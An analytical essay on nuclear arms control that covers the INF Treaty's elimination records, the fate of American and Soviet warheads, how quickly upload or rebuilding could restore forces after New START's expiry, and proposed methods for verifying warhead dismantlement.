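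In 2010, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, announced that workers at its Pantex plant in Texas had begun taking W84s apart. It wrote in its press release that the warhead "remains in the inactive stockpile". Kristensen compared the release with a budget request and the department's stockpile plan, and pointed out that the W84 had been out of the stockpile for several years. The NNSA told him that it would correct the release. The mistake was probably innocent, but it shows how much an outsider depends on the owner's paperwork once the inspectors' record has ended.

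Components from a dismantled W84 might be reused. The Obama administration had decided that nuclear components from one type of warhead could go into another, and the NNSA told Kristensen that it would assess retired warheads, including the W84, for reuse. The agency added that it would be "premature to assume" that W84 components were for immediate disposal.

Published figures for W84 production disagree. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 350, Kristensen gives 400, and a figure of 530 also circulates. The lowest is hard to reconcile with Kristensen's estimate that about 380 were still waiting for dismantlement or reuse in 2010. The Archive's page is also unreliable on dates. It puts the first production units in June 1983 but "initial manufacture" in June 1984, after the warhead had gone into service.

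The highest number would mean the United States built more W84s than the 443 cruise missiles it eliminated. That is possible if plants made many spares, but the W85 figures suggest the opposite pattern, with fewer warheads than missiles. Kristensen and colleagues still used 400 in 2026, and that is probably the best estimate. Some of the 20 or so warheads missing from the 2010 figure may have been used up in tests or inspections.

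In its September 2024 stockpile plan, the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) listed among its accomplishments that it had "completed all planned W84 weapons dismantlement". Kristensen and colleagues take this to mean that Pantex has dismantled every remaining W84, after about 15 years of work. They are probably right, but "all planned" could exclude a few warheads that the department meant to keep whole, for example for research. The department's public account of the work gives no total and refers readers to a classified annex for more detail.

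The U.S. Department of Energy assigns components from retired weapons to reuse, storage, surveillance (checks on how parts age) or further disassembly. It does not say what it did with the W84's parts. As of 2026, 38 years after production ended, there are probably no assembled W84s left. Their plutonium and other components may be in storage or already in use in other programmes.

### What became of the Soviet warheads

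The elimination record is even less informative about the Soviet side. The Soviet Union eliminated 654 SS-20s, each able to carry three warheads, so a full set would have been 1,962 warheads. The number may have been lower, because many of the missiles were not deployed and the Soviets may not have built three warheads for each one. The American figures also give reason not to infer the number of warheads from the number of missiles.

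The Soviets, like the Americans, could take the warheads off before crushing the SS-20's front section and reentry vehicles. For the shorter-range SS-12 and SS-23, they could instead blow up the front section together with the missile.

An American official could learn from these procedures that the warheads from deployed SS-20s had lost their reentry vehicles, so the Soviets would have needed replacements to fly them on another ballistic missile. But the requirement covered only deployed missiles, and the Soviets could have kept spare reentry vehicles from the others. The procedures don't show whether the Soviets stored the warheads, took them apart or used them in other weapons.

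Any account of what happened next has to rely on Soviet or Russian statements, intelligence, or what the Soviet Union did with its other retired warheads. If Moscow said it had dismantled the SS-20's warheads, that might well be true, but it would be much weaker evidence than an elimination record with an American signature. It would probably also be weaker than the American evidence on the W84. Kristensen and colleagues consider the United States the most transparent nuclear-armed state, though they still have to estimate many of its numbers. The dismantlement of the Soviet INF warheads is therefore unverified, but it may have happened.

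### Two claims from the Senate hearings

In January 1988, Glitman assured senators that the treaty provided for making the warhead inoperable and that the owner would save only the fissile material. This was wrong for the American warheads. The United States converted the W85 into a bomb, and the first one was ready 13 months after engineering work began. It stored complete W84s for about two decades.

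The treaty did not require anyone to remove the tritium from a W84, and an owner who removed it could put it back. This weakens one possible defense of Glitman, that a W84 without tritium was close to inoperable. His description became more accurate when Pantex started dismantling W84s in 2010, but by then the United States was acting on its own decision and was considering whether to reuse components besides the fissile material.

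Lugar's claim that reuse was impractical is harder to judge. He was talking about putting Soviet warheads on other missiles, so the American bombs do not directly refute him. But they make his comparison with old car engines look weak, because the W85 was less than ten years old and the American military found a use for it almost immediately.

In 1987, a joint study by the US Army and the Department of Energy concluded that fitting the W85 to the older Pershing IA was technically and financially feasible. The government dropped the idea when it signed the INF Treaty, which also required eliminating the Pershing IA. The study shows that American engineers considered moving a warhead between missiles realistic, though it doesn't show that a Soviet warhead would have been equally adaptable.

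The W84 gives Lugar some support. Nuclear Weapon Archive suggested in 2001 that engineers could probably adapt it to other cruise missiles or bombs relatively easily. Officials later considered it for the Long Range Standoff missile, a new air-launched cruise missile, but rejected it because it did not meet the size and weight requirements. They chose a version of the W80 that is almost 100 pounds lighter than the W84. The U.S. Department of Energy expects to start producing that version in fiscal year 2027.

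Reuse therefore depended on whether a given warhead fitted a given weapon. The W85 was easy to put into a bomb because its designers had based it on a bomb design. The W84 belonged to the same family but was too big for the missile that needed a warhead. To know whether an SS-20 warhead could have gone on another Soviet missile, the senators would have needed its weight, its dimensions and the design of the new reentry vehicle.

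## Estimating how fast the capability could return

American engineers took 13 months to develop and produce the first bomb made from a W85, starting with a finished warhead and aircraft that could carry the bomb. A government that had kept only the warhead would also have to build a missile, and one that had kept only the plutonium would have to build both. Arms control specialists call this rebuilding "reconstitution". The inspectors who signed elimination records did not have to estimate how long reconstitution would take, but readers need that estimate to know what an elimination achieved.

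### Three ways back

The quickest way to restore the capability is usually upload, which means putting stored warheads on missiles that carry fewer than they can hold. The owner needs working warheads, reentry vehicles to protect them, and missiles whose payload bus (the platform that carries and releases the warheads) has room for them. Crews must then open the silos one by one or wait for each submarine to come into port.

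Satellites can photograph some of this work. When the US Air Force took a missile silo in Wyoming out of service in 2025 without saying when, Kristensen and colleagues estimated the date from pictures of vehicles and an open silo door. But such pictures don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

Remote sensors can apparently rule out a large upload of warheads, but not a small one. In the last years of New START, the State Department could not confirm that Russia was within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, because Russia refused on-site inspections (NTI's *The End of New START*). *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.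 The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* attributes this judgment to national technical means.

Building new missiles for stored warheads takes longer and is much easier to see. The owner needs rocket motors, guidance equipment, launchers and flight tests. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's missile forces said crews had loaded the last new missile into a silo at Kozelsk, but satellite pictures from March 2026 showed two silos there where construction had not begun. Russia had planned to introduce its new heavy ICBM, the Sarmat, in 2018. Outsiders know of a successful flight in April 2022 and a failure in September 2024 that badly damaged the test silo. As of March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues believed no Sarmat was on duty. Russia announced another successful test on 12 May 2026.

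The owner can also make new warheads from stored plutonium and uranium. That requires a plant to produce plutonium pits, as well as explosives, electronics and people who know how to put them together. This is slow even for the United States. Congress told the National Nuclear Security Administration to produce at least 80 pits a year by 2030, and in 2021 the agency admitted it would miss the target. The larger of its two planned plants, at Savannah River, is due between 2032 and 2035.

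Satellites can photograph a pit factory, but they can't count the warheads made from its pits. For several years American intelligence has put Russia's stock of shorter-range nuclear warheads at between 1,000 and 2,000. In 2020 US Strategic Command predicted that the number would grow significantly, but in March 2026 the State Department reported no sign of a large-scale increase. The prediction seems to have been wrong, though Russia could have added several hundred warheads and still be within the estimated range.

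### A simple model of rebuild time

Suppose the owner makes every missing part at the same time. The weapon is ready when the last part is ready, so the rebuild time T is the longest of the times for the missile (M), the launcher (L) and the warhead (W):

T = max(M, L, W)

The following numbers are invented. Building a missile takes 24 months, a launcher 12 and a warhead 60, while refurbishing a stored warhead takes 6. The table gives the rebuild time for each combination of what the owner kept and lost.

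| | Missile and launcher kept | Missile and launcher destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead kept | 6 months | 24 months |
| Warhead destroyed | 60 months | 60 months |

An owner who keeps the warhead can restore the weapon in 24 months if the missile and launcher are destroyed, compared with 6 months if they are not. If the warhead is destroyed too, restoring the weapon takes 60 months. Destroying the missile and launcher adds nothing to that delay, because the owner can rebuild both while waiting for the new warhead.

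Keeping the warhead saves no time when the missile or launcher is the slowest part. If a new missile took 72 months in this example, the owner would wait 72 months with or without the old warhead. In general, the time saved is the time for a new warhead minus the longest of the other three times, or zero if that difference is negative.

Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's Minuteman III ICBM, comes close to this case. The Pentagon approved its engineering and manufacturing development in September 2020. The first test flight has since slipped from 2023 to as late as March 2028, and the missile may not be ready for service before fiscal year 2033. Kristensen and colleagues expect its new warhead, the W87-1, in the early 2030s. The Department of Energy still plans to put existing W87 warheads on the first Sentinels, which made more sense when the missile was due years before the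 new warhead.

The time needed to rebuild a whole force also depends on the rate of production. Suppose the owner wants 120 missiles with one warhead each. The first new missile takes 72 months and the first new warhead takes 60, and after that the factories make ten missiles and two warheads a month. All 120 missiles are ready after about 84 months, but the last new warhead isn't ready until about month 120. Keeping the old warheads therefore brings the full force forward by three years, though it doesn't make the first armed missile ready any sooner.

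The United States would have the same difficulty with Sentinel, because it plans to deploy 400 of the missiles. Making 400 new pits would take five years at 80 pits a year, or more than 13 years at 30 a year, the share assigned to Los Alamos.

The model also assumes that the owner can work on every part at once. If each part had to wait for the one before, the invented example would take 96 months with a new warhead or 42 with a refurbished one. Real programmes probably fall in between. Missile designers need to know the warhead's size and weight early, and one factory may handle several parts of the work. Pantex, for example, does all American warhead assembly and disassembly, so a rush to refurbish old warheads could delay new ones.

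### What the United States could upload

Kristensen and colleagues put the American military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads as of February 2026, with 1,770 deployed and 1,930 in storage. Another 1,342 retired but intact warheads were awaiting dismantlement. This group is shrinking slowly. The United States dismantled 69 warheads in 2023, down from an average of more than 1,000 a year in the 1990s.

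The land-based force has 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each. The Federation of American Scientists says that about half of them could carry three. Giving 200 missiles two more warheads each would add 400, for a total of 800.

The Federation describes these missiles as carrying the "Mk21A" reentry vehicle, which is almost certainly a slip for Mk12A. The Mk21A is a new vehicle for Sentinel, and the Air Force doesn't plan to start delivering it until fiscal year 2032. *United States nuclear weapons 2022* (2022) lists 200 missiles with the Mk12A, which carry one to three W78 warheads, and 200 with the Mk21, which carry a single W87. The 2026 edition also says that missiles with the Mk12A could take two or three warheads. A literal reader of the Federation's page might conclude that the United States could not add warheads to its ICBMs until the 2030s.

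The Air Force also keeps 50 empty silos ready to take missiles. If each of those missiles carried three warheads, the force could hold another 150, or 950 in all. But there are only about 800 warheads for the ICBM force, and the first 200 missiles would already have used up the spares. Filling the silos would therefore let the Air Force spread its warheads over more missiles, but reaching 950 would require warheads from elsewhere. The Federation also gives 800 as the maximum and expects reloading the silos to take several years.

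Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how long it would take to add warheads to the missiles already in place. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that at least some of them would need a different payload bus, and that the cost and duration of the work are unclear. The Air Force practises by occasionally test-launching a Minuteman III with several unarmed reentry vehicles.

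Submarines could take on more warheads sooner. In September 2022 the United States had 220 deployed Trident missiles with 981 warheads, or about four and a half per missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Each Trident can hold eight, so filling all 220 would have added 779 warheads, slightly below the Federation's theoretical figure of 800 to 900.

The Federation thinks 400 to 500 is more realistic. If every missile carried eight warheads, a crew could not launch a small strike, and war planners want to keep that option. The work would take many months because each submarine has to return to port in turn. The Navy also disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 submarines to comply with New START. Reopening all 56 would take several months and possibly years.

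Bombers could return to nuclear alert fastest. They have not carried nuclear weapons on alert since 1992, but about 300 weapons are stored at their bases, and crews could load them within days or weeks. The Federation estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for bombers. Under New START's counting rule, the official total for the bomber force in September 2022 was 43, so a government that relied on the treaty figure would have missed almost all of this capability.

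The treaty also let the United States convert 30 of its 76 B-52s to carry only conventional weapons. In a 2018 letter, Russia complained that this was too easy to undo. It said technicians had removed a code switch and a connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch, and capped some of the wiring. In 2024 an official in the B-52 programme reportedly called restoring the aircraft "relatively easy", although Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, expected it to be expensive. Russia seems to have had a point, because a B-52 with its tail cut off is much harder to restore than one with a missing switch, even if neither counts as a nuclear bomber under a treaty.

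### The Russian figures

Russia has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that 1,796 of these are deployed long-range warheads, about 810 are long-range warheads in storage, and 1,794 are for shorter-range weapons. Roughly 1,020 retired warheads await dismantlement. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives a world total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including retired ones. Russia and the United States own about 10,460 of them.

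The next table combines these figures with the Federation's. The two sets are not independent, because the same group of researchers produced both.

| Force | Deployed, early 2026 | Possible addition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ICBMs | 400 | 400 | Not published; several years to fill the empty silos |
| US submarines | 970 | 400–500 (at most 800–900) | Many months |
| US bombers | 300 | About 500 | Days or weeks |
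| Russian ICBMs | 892 | 200–400 | Several years |
| Russian submarines | 704 | 200–300 | Months |
| Russian bombers | 200 | About 390 | Hours or days |

Kristensen and colleagues also write that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%, a figure they take from a 2023 analysis. Their own 2026 estimates imply a smaller increase, about 45%, if Russia deployed all 810 of its stored long-range warheads.

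The ICBM estimates are the least certain. The Federation estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to these missiles, but according to the 2026 count they hold 892 and can carry 1,092, which leaves room for only 200. Much of the uncertainty is about the Yars, Russia's main ICBM. Kristensen and colleagues credit it with up to three warheads, whereas The Insider reports that Western analysts think it could carry six. Russia has about 207 of these missiles, so the difference amounts to roughly 600 warheads. Adding that many would use most of the estimated stock of spare long-range warheads for all Russia's forces.

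### Since New START expired

Neither government is known to have ordered an upload since the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to the limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but that the United States let the treaty expire without a formal reply. On the day it expired, Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

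On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, promised parliament that Russia would keep to the limits, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Russia no longer shares data or admits inspectors, so the United States has to check compliance from a distance.

The United States gave no matching promise. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. According to the Antiwar.com article *State Department Official*, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later denied that there was a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits. He also called New START a "bad deal".

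Much of the alarming news since then has been about options, and none of the statements below amounts to an order. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said on 6 February that the United States had non-deployed nuclear capacity it could use "if directed by the president". Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could put several warheads on its Minuteman IIIs and make every B-52 nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. Its commander, General Thomas Bussiere, had said much the same before the treaty expired (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*). The New York Times reported on 9 February that the administration appeared to be reviewing ways to deploy more weapons (TRT World's *US considers expanding nuclear arsenal, resuming underground testing* (2026)).

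Congress has gone a little further, with two measures that make a quick return easier. In July 2025 it provided $62 million for converting the disabled submarine tubes after 1 March 2026. It had already authorised the Air Force to restore the B-52s, but did not require it to.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, told senators on 3 February that the United States should avoid facing "a rapid Russian upload campaign" while also dealing with China's growing arsenal (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). She feared that if the United States began to expand its force, Russia could expand its own faster. The estimates in the table don't show a clear Russian lead, except perhaps for bombers. Russian ICBMs would take years to upload, and the Federation of American Scientists believes that both countries face similar constraints.

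Some months after the expiry, Trump told Newsmax that the United States was talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation. He also expected China to catch up within five years, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*САЩ обсъжда с Русия и Китай ядреното разоръжаване*), which cited Reuters. Such talks do not limit any country's warheads.

### Missiles in the INF Treaty's range

Ground-launched missiles of the range banned by the INF Treaty returned very quickly. According to the United States, Russia had them again before the treaty ended.

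The American accusation of 2014 concerned a cruise missile called the 9M729. American officials estimated that it could fly about 2,500 kilometres, well within the banned range. Russia deployed the first two battalions in late 2017 and had four by December 2018, with nearly 100 missiles including spares, according to US intelligence sources. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country 23 times since that August, and photographs of debris later confirmed its use.

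Russia also has a newer ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, which it first fired at Ukraine in November 2024, five years after the treaty ended. It can carry at least six reentry vehicles. The one Russia fired was conventional, and Putin called the weapon "not nuclear", but the Pentagon said Russia could refit it with nuclear warheads. Russia appears to have stationed some in Belarus by the end of 2025.

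The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after its withdrawal from the INF Treaty took effect. The missile was a conventionally armed version of the Tomahawk, which the Navy had been firing from ships for decades, so the United States had been missing little more than a land-based launcher. The US Army has since deployed one.

Russia may have benefited in the same way. Its Kalibr cruise missile, which the treaty allowed on ships and submarines, has the same reported range as the 9M729. Both countries destroyed their old ground-launched missiles under the treaty but kept factories and engineers that could make very similar ones.

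A new American land-based nuclear missile is still only an option. Artur Kacprzyk, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, says in Górski's interview *F-35s and new missiles* that support for one is growing in Congress and among American experts. Supporters argue that it could be ready before 2030.

There is no public evidence that warheads kept under the INF Treaty played any part in this return. The new American missiles are conventional, and by 2019 the United States had long since turned its W85s into bombs and begun dismantling its W84s. The 9M729 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 30 nuclear warheads for it. Their origin is unknown. Many of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons are decades old, so a few old INF warheads or their material could be among them. But Russia had well over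 a thousand other warheads for shorter-range weapons and was free to make more, so it could have armed the 9M729 even if the Soviet Union had destroyed every SS-20 warhead.

In the model, the missile was the slowest part to replace, and keeping the warheads made no difference to how fast the capability could return. This supports the negotiators' focus on missiles in 1987, although it partly reflects how many other warheads both countries had. A state whose only warheads were the ones on its eliminated missiles would have gained much more by keeping them.

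Defenders of the treaty can reply that it still led to three decades without such missiles. This is nearly right for the United States, which destroyed its last INF missiles in 1991 and did not test a new one until 2019. For Russia, if the American finding is correct, the gap was about 26 years, from the last Soviet elimination in 1991 to the first 9M729 deployment in 2017, and Russia was developing and testing the missile well before then.

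Russia disputes the finding. It first denied breaking the treaty, then in early 2019 acknowledged the missile but said its range was legal. The public evidence is incomplete because the American case rests largely on intelligence. The debris in Ukraine proves that the missile exists and works, but not how far it can fly. But NATO also accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and Russia's late admission that the missile existed makes its earlier denials harder to trust.

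Even if the American account is right, the violation was small compared with what the treaty had removed. Kristensen and colleagues assume that Russia has 16 launchers for the 9M729, whereas the Soviet Union eliminated 825. Europe went a quarter century without a large force of these weapons, a considerable achievement for a treaty that left every warhead intact.

Destroying the old missiles could not by itself have delayed replacements for that long, since both countries could have built them within a few years. They waited because both governments mostly chose to respect the treaty's ban on new missiles. The elimination records signed by 1991 were still accurate in 2017, when Russia deployed the first 9M729s, because they covered only the missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed.

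## Verifying the warheads and the nuclear material themselves

For an elimination record to cover warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning its design. Their government would also need some assurance that the owner was not hiding other warheads. The INF Treaty provided for neither, although it let American inspectors measure radiation from Soviet warheads.

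### Neutron readings under the INF Treaty

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20 instead. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through a canister wall, so a detector outside gave different readings for the SS-20, which had three warheads, and the SS-25, which had one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited an SS-20 base and an SS-25 base and measured the neutrons coming from missiles in their canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks for later inspections. At a converted base, the inspectors measured each canister from outside while their escorts watched. If the reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile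 passed. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister for inspection. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The test could tell the two missiles apart even with a 50% margin, because three similar warheads would emit about three times as many neutrons as one. Inspectors used it only on missiles in canisters and never on warheads in storage, so it could not count the Soviet Union's warheads. It was still the only verification provision in the treaty that dealt with the nuclear components, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia.

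Inspectors under START and New START used the same kind of detector for the simpler task of confirming that objects declared non-nuclear really were. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that Russian specialists examined a newer model for 30 days before they would accept it, even though this check reveals no design secrets, since a non-nuclear object has none. Confirming that an object is a warhead requires much more trust in the equipment.

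### The Biden Condition

In August 1992, Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, opened a hearing on what would happen to the warheads withdrawn under START I and the planned START II. The Soviet Union had broken up eight months earlier, and thousands of its warheads were about to come off their missiles. The hearing record, *Military Implications of START I and START II* (1992), gives the terms of a condition that the Foreign Relations Committee had just attached to START I. Joseph Biden, who had dismissed Helms's warhead argument four years earlier, sponsored the condition.

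The Biden Condition required the president to seek an arrangement with Russia, including reciprocal inspections and data exchanges. Each government would monitor the number of nuclear weapons in the other's stockpile, and the location and inventory of plants that could produce or process significant quantities of fissile material.

John Warner, a Republican from Virginia, asked whether START II would be achievable if it had to include such controls, and whether they were in the American interest. Strom Thurmond doubted that the United States should give anyone complete access to the Pantex plant. Von Hippel, who was testifying, answered that the condition only obliged the president to seek an agreement. He thought the reluctance was American, because the Russian foreign minister had proposed an exchange of stockpile information that February.

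Von Hippel also pointed to a double standard. Congress was paying to help Russia transport and store its surplus weapons, on condition that Russia did not reuse their nuclear material in new ones, but the Bush administration wanted to keep that option for American warheads. He expected this to get Boris Yeltsin's government into trouble with Russian conservatives once they noticed.

The full Senate kept the condition when it approved START I in October 1992. But the condition only required seeking an agreement, which is easy to do without reaching one, and START II, which Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, did not cover the warheads themselves.

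### START III

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin went further in their Helsinki joint statement of 21 March 1997 (Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997)). It said that a START III treaty would limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. The treaty would also include measures on the "transparency" of warhead inventories and the destruction of warheads. One stated purpose was to prevent a rapid increase in warhead numbers (an upload).

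The statement did not specify how many warheads the two countries would destroy or what inspectors would be allowed to see. A year later the American government still hadn't decided. In a report to Congress, included in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Clinton Report on US-Russia Helsinki Joint Statement* (1998), Clinton wrote that officials were developing objectives and options. He acknowledged that both the administration and Congress were concerned about how little they knew of Russia's stockpile.

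Negotiations on START III were to begin once START II entered into force, which never happened. The Russian parliament did not approve START II until April 2000, according to NTI's *START II*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that Russia had made its agreement conditional on the survival of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. When the United States withdrew from that treaty in June 2002, Russia declared START II void. The proposal to destroy warheads therefore failed over a dispute about missile defence, before negotiators had to find out whether they could verify the destruction.

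### The Trilateral Initiative

Russia proposed a less ambitious project, the Trilateral Initiative, in 1996. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, worked out how the agency could monitor material from weapons. The United States had already put 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA inspection in 1993, but it could withdraw them at any time. Under the initiative, the material would stay under monitoring until it was no longer usable for weapons, with a few exceptions, such as transfer to another country where the IAEA would keep inspecting it.

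In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition that the participants considered. The easiest was to accept only material whose form was not secret, and the hardest was to follow a warhead from the moment technicians removed it from its missile. In between, the IAEA could confirm that an item was a warhead of a particular model, or it could accept material in secret shapes without asking whether it came from a warhead. The participants chose this last option.

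This was a practical choice, but it left the two sets of records unlinked. An INF inspector could have confirmed that a missile's front section had been crushed, and an IAEA inspector could have confirmed that a container held weapons plutonium, but neither could have confirmed that the plutonium came from that missile.

The participants based their sample sizes on the assumption that a government might gain a strategic advantage by taking back about 1% of the monitored material. If a store holds 1,000 containers and the owner has secretly emptied ten, an inspector who opens 100 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one empty container. To reach 95%, she has to open about 260. The calculation applies only to containers that the owner has put in the store.

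By November 2001, the two governments had nearly agreed on a model contract with the IAEA. In September 2002, the three parties declared the work a success and ended it. Shea attributes the project's end mainly to the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, which were less interested in it than their predecessors. A separate agreement on plutonium had also drawn attention away from it. No country has submitted material under the scheme.

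Accounts differ on how close the scheme was to being ready. The participants concluded in their final report, which Shea quotes, that no technical problem would stop the IAEA from verifying plutonium. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) lists several unsettled questions, including how each party could trust the measuring equipment and what would make a submission irreversible. The participants had also developed their method only for plutonium, not uranium. Cost was probably a minor obstacle, since one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year. The scheme seems close to ready for plutonium in storage but far from ready for warheads.

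### Uranium for power stations

A commercial contract removed more material from weapons than any other arrangement. In 1993, Russia agreed to convert about 500 tons of bomb-grade uranium into reactor fuel, which the United States would buy and resell to its power companies. KEDT's *Megatons To Megawatts* (2013) reports that the last shipment arrived in December 2013. By then, Russia had earned about $17 billion, and the fuel had supplied a tenth of American electricity for two decades. Matthew Bunn of Harvard estimated that the uranium was enough for 20,000 bombs.

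Philip Sewell, who worked on the deal for the Department of Energy, said Russian officials refused at first out of pride. But their nuclear industry had nearly a million workers who were not earning a living wage, and the Americans were offering cash. The physics also made the deal easier, because bomb-grade uranium becomes useless for weapons when technicians dilute it with ordinary uranium until only a few percent is the fissile isotope. American reactors then used the diluted uranium as fuel.

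The contract covered a quantity of uranium, not particular weapons. Some of the uranium may have come from SS-20 warheads, but the sales don't show that, and they couldn't show how much Russia had kept.

### Plutonium, from 2000 to 2026

Plutonium is harder to get rid of. Von Hippel told the senators in 1992 that even a terrorist group could quickly separate diluted plutonium by chemical means. Under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, mainly by turning it into reactor fuel. Using it in a reactor changes the proportions of its isotopes and leaves it mixed with intensely radioactive waste.

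The United States spent billions of dollars on a fuel plant in South Carolina that never produced any fuel. The US government decided instead to dilute the plutonium and bury it in New Mexico, and Russia objected that the Americans could dig it up. Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, during a wider breakdown in relations. In his decree, he promised that Russia would not use the plutonium for weapons or any other military purpose.

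Russia has now left the agreement altogether. The lower house of parliament voted for withdrawal on 8 October 2025 and the upper house on 22 October, and Putin signed the law on 27 October (the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025)). The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) argues that the 2016 promise remains in place. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) calls the promise's legal status unclear but concludes that it seems to hold until another decree revokes it. Even if the promise does remain in place, Russia can now withdraw it on its own.

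The American plutonium may become fuel after all. In June 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was in advanced negotiations with industry about its surplus plutonium. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, citing The Hill, reports that five companies would receive about 20 tonnes and that the talks are not finished. The plan would provide a new source of fuel and avoid burial costs that some estimates put at $20 billion. The reported plan does not require Russia to do anything in return.

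### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

The radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals its design. Its gamma-ray energies show which isotopes it contains, and its neutrons help show how much plutonium there is. Neither government wants the other to have this information. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping anyone else acquire the bomb, so they cannot share the information with IAEA inspectors either. But inspectors need to learn something about an object to tell whether it is a warhead.

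In an **attribute check**, the inspector tests whether an item has agreed properties. The Trilateral Initiative checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a minimum set for the facility. Weapons-grade meant at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. A gamma-ray detector measured the plutonium isotopes. To determine the mass, the participants added a detector that recorded how often several neutrons arrived together, because a plutonium atom that splits releases several at once.

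Any sufficiently heavy lump of weapons-grade plutonium passes these checks. That was acceptable for a project that aimed to put plutonium under guard, but it would be a serious weakness if the checks were used to certify that a warhead had been eliminated, because an owner with spare plutonium could hand that in and keep the weapons.

A template check compares the item with a known example of the same type. The INF benchmarks were a crude template, since the inspectors compared each canister with a reading from a real SS-25. A more detailed template could tell a complete warhead from a lump of plutonium. However, the recording used as the template would contain design secrets, so the inspector could not be allowed to keep or read it. She would also need to know that the reference warhead was real. One solution is to let her choose it from a missile on active duty, because a fake warhead there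 would leave the owner with a missile that didn't work.

Both methods can use an information barrier, a sealed system that makes the full measurement but displays only the answer. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) presented the idea on behalf of American, Russian and IAEA scientists. The prototype, the AVNG, was a large box. Technicians put a container inside, and a green or red light showed the answer to each question. If anyone opened the box during a secret measurement, the system shut down.

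The owner of the warhead may suspect that such a box hides a recorder, while the inspector may suspect that someone has wired the green light to come on every time. According to Mayhew, if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, American or Russian specialists would have examined it by methods they would not disclose, and the IAEA would then have needed to make sure that they hadn't altered it. If they rejected it, they might not have given a reason or even returned it. The participants decided that all three parties should design, build and test the equipment together, but the project closed before they could. American and Russian laboratories continued the work and demonstrated the AVNG in 2009 to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. The IAEA would still have to be convinced that the device was trustworthy before relying on it.

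### A radiograph with the secret cancelled out

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their version, neutrons pass through an object and strike a grid of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form an image. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with the reverse of the image that a true warhead would make. If the object is genuine, the two images cancel and the inspector sees uniform grey.

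Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two sides agree every pixel should finish at 5,000 counts. At one pixel, a true warhead adds 2,000, so the owner preloads 3,000. At another, behind a thicker part of the warhead, it adds only 500, so the owner preloads 4,500. Both pixels finish at about 5,000, so the inspector cannot tell which one was behind the thicker part.

Neutron counts vary by chance, with a typical spread equal to the square root of the expected total. For 5,000 counts the spread is about 71, so a reading of 4,950 or 5,080 is normal. If the owner presents a false item that adds 2,400 counts at the first pixel, the total is 5,400. The excess of 400 is 5.7 times the spread, which would almost never happen by chance.

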